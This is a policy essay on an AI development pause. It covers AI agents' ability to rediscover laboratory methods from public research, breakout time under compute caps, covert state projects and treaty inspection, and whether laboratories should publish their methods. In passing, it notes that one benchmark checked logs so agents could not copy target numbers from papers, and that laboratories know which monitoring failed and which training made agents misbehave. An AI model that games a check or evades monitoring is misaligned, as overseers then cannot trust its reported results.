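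The most informative recent test is *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which used one published number from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent received the paper, anything its authors had released, and enough chip time to repeat the experiment. It succeeded if it ran the experiment itself and got the same number, within a tolerance. A separate model checked the logs so that agents could not simply copy the number from the paper.

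The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers when their code, data and weights had been released. Without the weights, it had to train the model first and reproduced 27%. When the code was missing too, and the agent had to build the method from the written description, the best score was 15%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 12% of those papers. For comparison, one long-running human effort reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code.

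These agents had enough chips, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Agents may well overcome a bad habit like this sooner than they would a lack of ability.

Each agent also had only one try at each paper. Ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that misreads a paper once will often misread it again, but a user who ran the agent many times could surely beat 12%.

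*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects results from several older tests, on which scores have risen steeply. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun published code, the record was 21% in 2024, and a model from late 2025 scored 78%. The benchmark's maintainers now consider it solved. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the record rose from 17% to 64% between October 2024 and February 2026. The survey warns that almost all such results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The same caution applies to the results of Salunkhe and colleagues, who did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, the models an outsider would be most likely to use if a pause began now.

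Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), is more pessimistic, concluding from two benchmarks, MLReplicate and LMR-Bench, that frontier agents still largely fail to reproduce machine-learning results. MLReplicate is weak evidence for this, because Salunkhe and colleagues say it grades the manuscripts that research agents write and does not validate the experiments behind them.

A pause would stop the best open models from improving through larger training runs, but people could still improve the software around them. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives an example from PaperBench, in which agents rebuild published papers from scratch. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored 22.6 with the better of two standard agent programs and 33.7 with a new one designed for long projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's own Codex software, scored 29.5.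 GLM-5's weights did not change, so this improvement would not have violated a cap on training.

All these tests are easier than rediscovering a secret, because the agent knows what result to aim for and usually has a description of how somebody got it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the real task. It was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents had to reproduce the improvement behind each new record, with or without a hint. The agents of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Today's agents are far stronger, so the test is worth running again.

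Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the rest of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. Someone looking for a laboratory's secret method would need those skills. But they could also use a different method, as long as it lowers the loss or raises the score, and a program can measure both.

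In the first year of a strict pause, leaks and talkative former staff would probably add more to public knowledge than rediscovery would. Over several years rediscovery could add more, because a leak happens once, while AI agents can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the chips. The gains from rediscovery would be largest for methods that show their value in small experiments.

### Does the public record stay public?

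The safest of the five premises is that public knowledge stays public. People all over the world hold copies of the best open-weight models and of the papers on how to train them, and no government could recall them all. One mechanism in Scher's catalogue, restricting AI chips to approved models, would make an old download harder to use on a monitored chip but would not delete it.

The record can still become less useful without disappearing. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested failed on 59% of the papers whose authors had released everything. One difficulty was that the researchers' computers seldom matched the hardware and software the authors had used, a problem that gets worse as published code ages. Skills also fade if nobody practises them. MIRI's draft forbids teaching prohibited research, so after ten years few people under 35 might have ever trained a large model.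 Competent teams would then be harder to find, and the public floor depends on what such teams could rebuild.

### March 2023

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training method secret, so the laboratories held useful secrets when the model was released. On WeirdML, the benchmark used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model matched GPT-4 until Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

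The six-month pause that the open letter asked for would have ended in September 2023. The letter let everyone publish and let followers train up to GPT-4's level, but the public floor would still have stayed below GPT-4 throughout. Meta's release of Llama 2 in July raised the floor, but not to GPT-4's level. A six-month pause can therefore seem to hold the floor in place simply because large replications take longer than six months.

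The delay probably came mainly from followers' lack of a large enough training run, rather than from secrecy. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, but Meta did not release an open model of the same size, OPT-175B, until almost two years later. After SemiAnalysis published details of GPT-4 in July 2023, an open equivalent took another year. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, 38 times what a cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed. Because GPT-4's strength came largely from scale, a cap that low in March 2023 would have kept followers from matching a model like it for a few years, until better methods made up the difference. If methods became three times as efficient each year, closing the 38-fold gap would have taken a little over three years.

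### December 2024

When OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, nobody had published a working recipe for a model like it. No pause was in force, and DeepSeek published one less than seven weeks later. If a pause fixes the public record below the real frontier, a pause on the day of o1's release would have kept such a recipe out of that record.

A cap of 10²⁴ operations could have stopped R1, and with it the publication of the period's most important secret, depending on how the rule defined a training run. The pretraining of V3, the model underneath R1, was over the limit, but DeepSeek had probably finished it by then. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The rule would have allowed this if it counted only new operations, but not if it added them to those already spent on V3.

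A ban on publishing would have worked better for a while. DeepSeek might have kept R1 to itself, leaving DAPO without the published score it set out to match. But most of the ingredients were already in the public record, and OpenAI had shown that a method existed. The public floor in December 2024 was therefore higher than the best open recipe suggested, because a good team could combine those ingredients within months into a method that nobody had yet assembled in public. Even if a pause fixes the contents of the public record, people can still draw new conclusions from it.

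In hindsight, the argument holds up well for the date when the secret was mostly scale, and poorly for the date when it was an idea that needed little compute.

### December 2026

The laboratories' current secrets could be of either type. OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply, and outsiders do not know how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A third possibility is training environments for agents, which a team would have to rebuild one by one because neither a simple idea nor more chips would replace them.

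Outsiders will be able to tell whether the public record was behind the frontier only when somebody publishes an equivalent of the secret method. If that takes as long after the announcement as it did for o1, it will happen in the spring of 2027, or in the spring of 2028 if it takes as long as it did for GPT-4. Some secret methods may never become public, so any later comparison will omit them.

AI agents make the earlier cases a less reliable guide. In March 2023 no open model could do useful research, and in December 2024 the best agents could rerun only about a fifth of the hardest published experiments on CORE-Bench. Today an outsider can download a model stronger than any that existed on either date. If agents greatly speed up rediscovery, four months will be too long an estimate for a simple method.

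A strict pause would also make the question harder to answer. The claims about GPT-4 and o1 could be checked because Meta and DeepSeek kept training and publishing. If the law forbade both, no one could tell from the lack of new public methods whether outsiders had made no progress or had made some and kept it secret.

### A fixed level and a fixed gap

The argument's conclusion combines two claims, that the public record stays at the same level and that it remains below what insiders know. One can be true without the other, because the second also depends on what happens to the insiders.

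If insiders' methods get *I* times as much from each unit of compute as some fixed baseline, and public methods get *P* times as much, then

gap in method = *I* / *P*

The floor stays at the same level if *P* is constant, and the gap stays the same size if *I* and *P* change at the same rate. The table below tracks an initially threefold gap over three years. Its rates are invented, except for the public rate in the last row, which is the estimate of 2.8 a year from earlier research.

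| Case | Change in insiders' methods per year | Change in public methods per year | Public methods after 3 years | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns or forgets | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | 3.0 |
| Insiders forget | ×0.9 | ×1 | ×1 | 2.2 |
| Outsiders rediscover | ×1 | ×1.2 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |
| Insiders forget and outsiders rediscover | ×0.9 | ×1.2 | ×1.7 | 1.3 |
| Compute cap only, with research continuing | ×3.2 | ×2.8 | ×22 | 4.5 |

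Under a compute cap alone, the public could get 22 times as much from each chip as on the first day of the pause and still be further behind the laboratories than before. The gap could shrink under a strict ban even if public knowledge did not change, because the laboratories could lose knowledge they had when the pause began.

A company that kept its files and most of its staff might lose very little knowledge in three years, since its code, data and logs would survive unless somebody deleted them. MIRI's draft does not restrict the scale of training runs below 10²² operations, and 16 H100 chips can finish such a run in about a week. Staff could therefore keep in practice on small models, provided they used permitted methods. They could not practise running tens of thousands of chips at once, and much of what the laboratories know about that is in the memories of people who have seen a large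 run go wrong. If those people left, their successors would have the written methods but would have to relearn how to rescue a failing run.

Forgetting would narrow the gap only in a weak sense, because outsiders would know no more than before. The files would still be valuable to anyone who obtained them, and a team with the code could recover the lost skills faster than one starting from the public record.

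## What the gap changes for cheating on a pause and for ending one

A laboratory's files and staff would make it easier to cheat during a pause and to restart AI development after one. How much they would help depends on how far the laboratory's methods were ahead of public ones when the pause began.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control for the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would have about a year to notice and respond.

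In September 2026 an advocate of an AI pause proposed the same design for AI. The limit would be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, such as a system that fully automates its own improvement or helps people make biological weapons. The advocate thinks governments could manage with one year of warning but doesn't trust the estimates, since a planned three years might turn out to be one, and a planned one year might turn out to be four months.

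The body in charge would also change the limit. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the body could order laboratories to delete the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, nobody could recall it, so the body would cut the number of chips that any one party may hold.

The advocate would also delete the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, because they speed up research on their successors. The advocate acknowledges that anyone could still start from the best open-weight model, which trails the laboratories' best internal models by eight or nine months. Deletion would also set the laboratories back less than it seems, because a company that lost its weights but kept its recipe would have to repeat the training run but not the research behind it.

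The advocate concedes that AI is harder to control than uranium in some respects. A better model helps researchers build its successor, so each further step takes less time, while enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. A large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips also already exists, whereas Iran had no bomb when it signed. But the most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

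The first of these contrasts is slightly overstated. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so the last steps to a bomb are quick too. The Iran agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the level a bomb needs. The same reasoning would support a low cap on AI.

### How a six-month lag becomes two years

Breakout time depends on how far a team has to go and how fast it can move:

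breakout time = remaining progress / speed

Suppose a team inside a leading laboratory needs 12 more months of progress, at the pre-pause speed, to reach a forbidden level of AI. An outside team working from the public record starts 6 months further back, so it needs 18. The pause limits chips so tightly that any secret project moves at a quarter of the old speed. The insiders would then need 48 months and the outsiders 72, assuming that speed stays constant, both teams follow the same path, and nothing leaks.

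The lag has grown from 6 months to 24, although neither team has learned or forgotten anything. "Six months behind" describes a gap in knowledge, and the time needed to close it depends on the restrictions.

AI that helps with research would change these figures again.

| Case | Insiders' breakout time | Outsiders' breakout time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
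| Cap slows both teams fourfold | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| Same cap, and AI doubles both teams' speed | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Same cap, and AI doubles only the insiders' speed | 24 | 72 | 48 |
| Outsiders start at a quarter of the old speed, and speed doubles with every 6 months' worth of progress | 18 | 42 | 24 |

The last row covers the case where AI becomes more useful for research as it improves. The insiders begin one doubling ahead and need 12 months for the first half of their path and 6 for the second. Their total of 18 months falls short of the two-to-three-year target, while the outsiders' 42 months exceeds it. An agency that assumed every cheater would start from published work would expect 42 months of warning and could get only 18.

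METR tentatively attributes most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI assistance, so the middle rows are not far-fetched for a team with plenty of chips. A hidden team, however, would have fewer chips for running AI researchers. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the writer considers covert projects much more worrying if the restrictions begin after AI can automate coding.

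### Why the warning time could shrink

The example assumes that the restrictions work equally well throughout the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a more worrying case, in which both sides stop improving their AI but the number of chips in the world keeps growing.

The follower in this model advances through its own research and through "diffusion", which is knowledge it picks up from the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, then

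catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first, and catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. A follower 6 months behind would need 12 months.

Adding chips shortens the time a cheating follower needs to catch up. In Gan's main case, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can do more research each month. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, while one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. The gap between the two sides' models stays the same until someone cheats, so no one can tell from test scores that the warning time has halved.

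Shorter warnings require more inspection, and Gan calculates when inspection would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The inspection is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway at the start of the pause would have a 68% chance of catching up before inspectors found out.

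The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the countries' payoffs without evidence, and the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The downward trend also depends on growing computing power. If a treaty stopped AI chip production as well, this cause of shorter warnings would disappear.

### Where each cheater starts

A state that hosts a leading laboratory could start cheating from the closed frontier, because its government could secretly use the laboratory's staff, code and unreleased models. The United States is in the strongest position to do this. China would start somewhere between the closed frontier and the public floor, since companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek know more than they publish. Most other states would start from the public floor, with an open-weight model to help them.

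The states best placed to cheat are therefore also the ones whose signatures matter most. Scher worries that the United States and China might each put some chips aside before inspectors arrived, then recruit some of their top scientists for a secret project. Scher and colleagues count secret projects by member states among the main ways their treaty could fail. A leader who suspected such a project might abandon the treaty and race openly.

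The danger of such a project would depend heavily on its computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* includes an estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

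A reader of the plan asked why a secret effort would need ten years for what an open race would achieve in about one. The project replied that the secret effort would have far fewer chips. In one version of the scenario, the cheaters have the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, while the rest of the world has about 100 million for AI research, or 200 times as many. The model that Tadepalli used for Anthropic's research gives a similar result. In that model, progress scales with research compute to the power 0.45, so with labour held constant, a year's work would take about 11 years with 200 times fewer chips. AI labour also needs chips, so the shortage would slow the cheaters further, though they could speed up by copying methods from others.

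In this estimate, the secret project has nearly all the laboratories' algorithms, not only the methods public today, because Plan A would publish them. Other estimates need to be checked for which methods they assume cheaters know. A breakout time based on published work may be right for a country with no leading laboratory but much too long for one with several.

The difference also affects what inspectors must watch. In a country that starts with only public knowledge, they could concentrate on chips and signs that it had obtained secret methods. In a country with leading laboratories, they would also need to know what staff were doing and who had access to files. Scher suggests interviews and resident auditors, like the two government inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. But if AI systems did most of the research, watching scientists would reveal much less, and inspectors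 would have to find out whether anyone was using models to do AI research.

The tools for checking what chips are doing are immature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before the tools were ready.

### Willingness to sign

*Introducing Plan A* argues that China has good reason to sign because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But a pause that leaves the American laboratories' methods secret would not produce a tie. In the worked example, the side with those methods could break out in 48 months, while the other might need up to 72. China could reasonably demand more inspection of American laboratories than it accepts for its own, or ask them to disclose their methods.

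American officials have the opposite worry, that if rules let followers catch up to the leader, the United States would give up some or all of its lead and might get only a promise in return. A lead makes a pause safer for the country that holds it, because that country has more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

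Gan's treatment of the leader is less helpful for this question. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The follower could have less time if the leader's secret methods are better than it realises. When Gan lets the leader's breakout time shrink as computing power grows, the agreement in the main example can end after 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

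A state can also leave a treaty openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The aim is to let signatories leave in time if a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to threaten their lead. But four months could be too short for the states that remain if the one leaving already has the data centres and unpublished methods.

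### The cost of restarting

Nuclear and environmental treaties offer little guidance on how to end an AI pause. Finke found that none of the main ones sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out how to tell when development could safely continue. The compute limit would then rise in steps.

Raising it gradually is sensible because resources accumulate during a pause. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's main case, the world would have 64 times as much after three years. *Additional research for Plan A* cites the researcher Tom Davidson's term "dry tinder" for computing power that rules keep out of AI research. If the rules collapsed, developers could quickly redirect this computing power to AI research.

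A laboratory that kept its team together and preserved the records of its unpublished methods could restart soon after the pause ended, or just as quickly if the agreement broke down. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years, so governments should plan for an early collapse as well as an orderly end.

If the laboratories closed, lost their files and let their teams disperse, at least the public knowledge would remain. Society would have to rediscover the laboratories' secret methods. Public knowledge is roughly a year behind the leading laboratories today, so this might take about a year at the pre-pause speed, or two years if a gradual restart ran at half that speed.

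Recovering the missing methods after a pause could take less time than first developing them, because researchers would know what earlier models had achieved and would probably have better chips. Outsiders might also have rediscovered some of the methods during the pause. But new teams would have to repeat many experiments whose results the old teams never wrote down.

A year's delay would matter much more after a six-month pause than after a ten-year one. Some people would welcome the delay, since nobody could suddenly resume where the laboratories had left off. But the laboratories have unpublished knowledge about safety, such as which monitoring methods failed or which kinds of training made their agents misbehave. A team that rebuilt the models without this knowledge could repeat dangerous mistakes. Several teams might also restart from the same point and race each other, while a single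 laboratory with a clear lead could take more time to be careful.

### Should the laboratories publish their methods?

Governments could prevent most of this loss by making the laboratories publish their methods when a pause begins, but this would also give the methods to potential cheaters.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares several policies. Under "total research transparency", the public could see almost all algorithms, code and experiments, while model weights and some of the training data stayed secret. Under "filtered transparency", research would take place inside guarded sites, and auditors would publish reports with sensitive parts removed. The most secretive version, "algorithmic security", would also stop researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending information out. A fourth option would ban research that needs a lot of computing power,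 leaving much less new research to disclose.

The project gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under each of the first three policies. The estimates are for discoveries made during the plan, but applying them to the six-month gap in the worked example gives an idea of how much covert projects might gain from disclosure.

| Policy | Share that leaks | Outsiders' breakout time | Insiders' breakout time |
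|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect secrecy | 0% | 72 months | 48 months |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 69 | 48 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 61 | 48 |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 56 | 48 |

Total transparency shortens outsiders' breakout time by 16 months but does not change insiders'. If inspectors already plan for a cheater with the laboratories' methods, the shortest warning they must expect stays the same. But many more states and groups could break out almost as quickly, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

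One argument for publishing the laboratories' secret methods is that a restart would not depend on a few companies surviving the pause. Another is that far more researchers could look for safety problems. *total research transparency would be nice* draws on METR's work with AI companies, in which evaluators had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk of misaligned AI. They therefore could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The paper reports a friend's comparison of this to checking a building's security by asking the staff about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

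Publication would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company would gain little from a discovery that its rivals could copy immediately. It could also make cheating inside the official data centres harder, because cheaters could not predict which patterns outsiders would look for in the public logs. The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency mainly because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

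One argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published method if the agreement fails. One commenter on Plan A feared that a collapse would leave dozens of laboratories able to build superintelligence instead of a few. Publication would also destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China, as the METR post admits. The AI Futures Project expects opposition from leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch. It also sees a risk of "safety theater", because companies might avoid safety research whose results could embarrass them in public.

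To avoid helping cheaters, the plan would improve AI mainly by adding chips and would tightly restrict new algorithms, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. This would not protect the methods laboratories already have, which could save a cheater years of work, especially if it had too few chips for large experiments.

**Partial disclosure.** Laboratories could publish what outsiders need for safety research and give the rest to a body that both sides trust. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that companies voluntarily share much more about the science of AI progress. They think most leading companies in both countries already understand the general technical trends, so publishing those would not help rivals much. The most sensitive breakthroughs might go only to the US government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced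 in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

Such summaries could help a government judge whether a laboratory was safe, but they would not preserve the methods for a restart. The trusted body would need a sealed archive of code, data and notes for that, which it would open when the signatories agreed to resume. China would be very unlikely to accept an archive under sole American control, and a joint one would be an extremely attractive target for spies because a single theft could give a state every laboratory's methods.

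*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which countries first declare their chips and pause all new training, and companies open their algorithms only when training resumes under joint rules. This order seems safer than publishing everything on the first day, when a secret project would have the best chance of hiding chips. Until inspectors have accounted for nearly all the chips, keeping the algorithms in a sealed archive is more cautious, despite the risk of theft. If the pause lasted for years, the case for publication would grow stronger, because the staff who could explain the archive would forget or retire.
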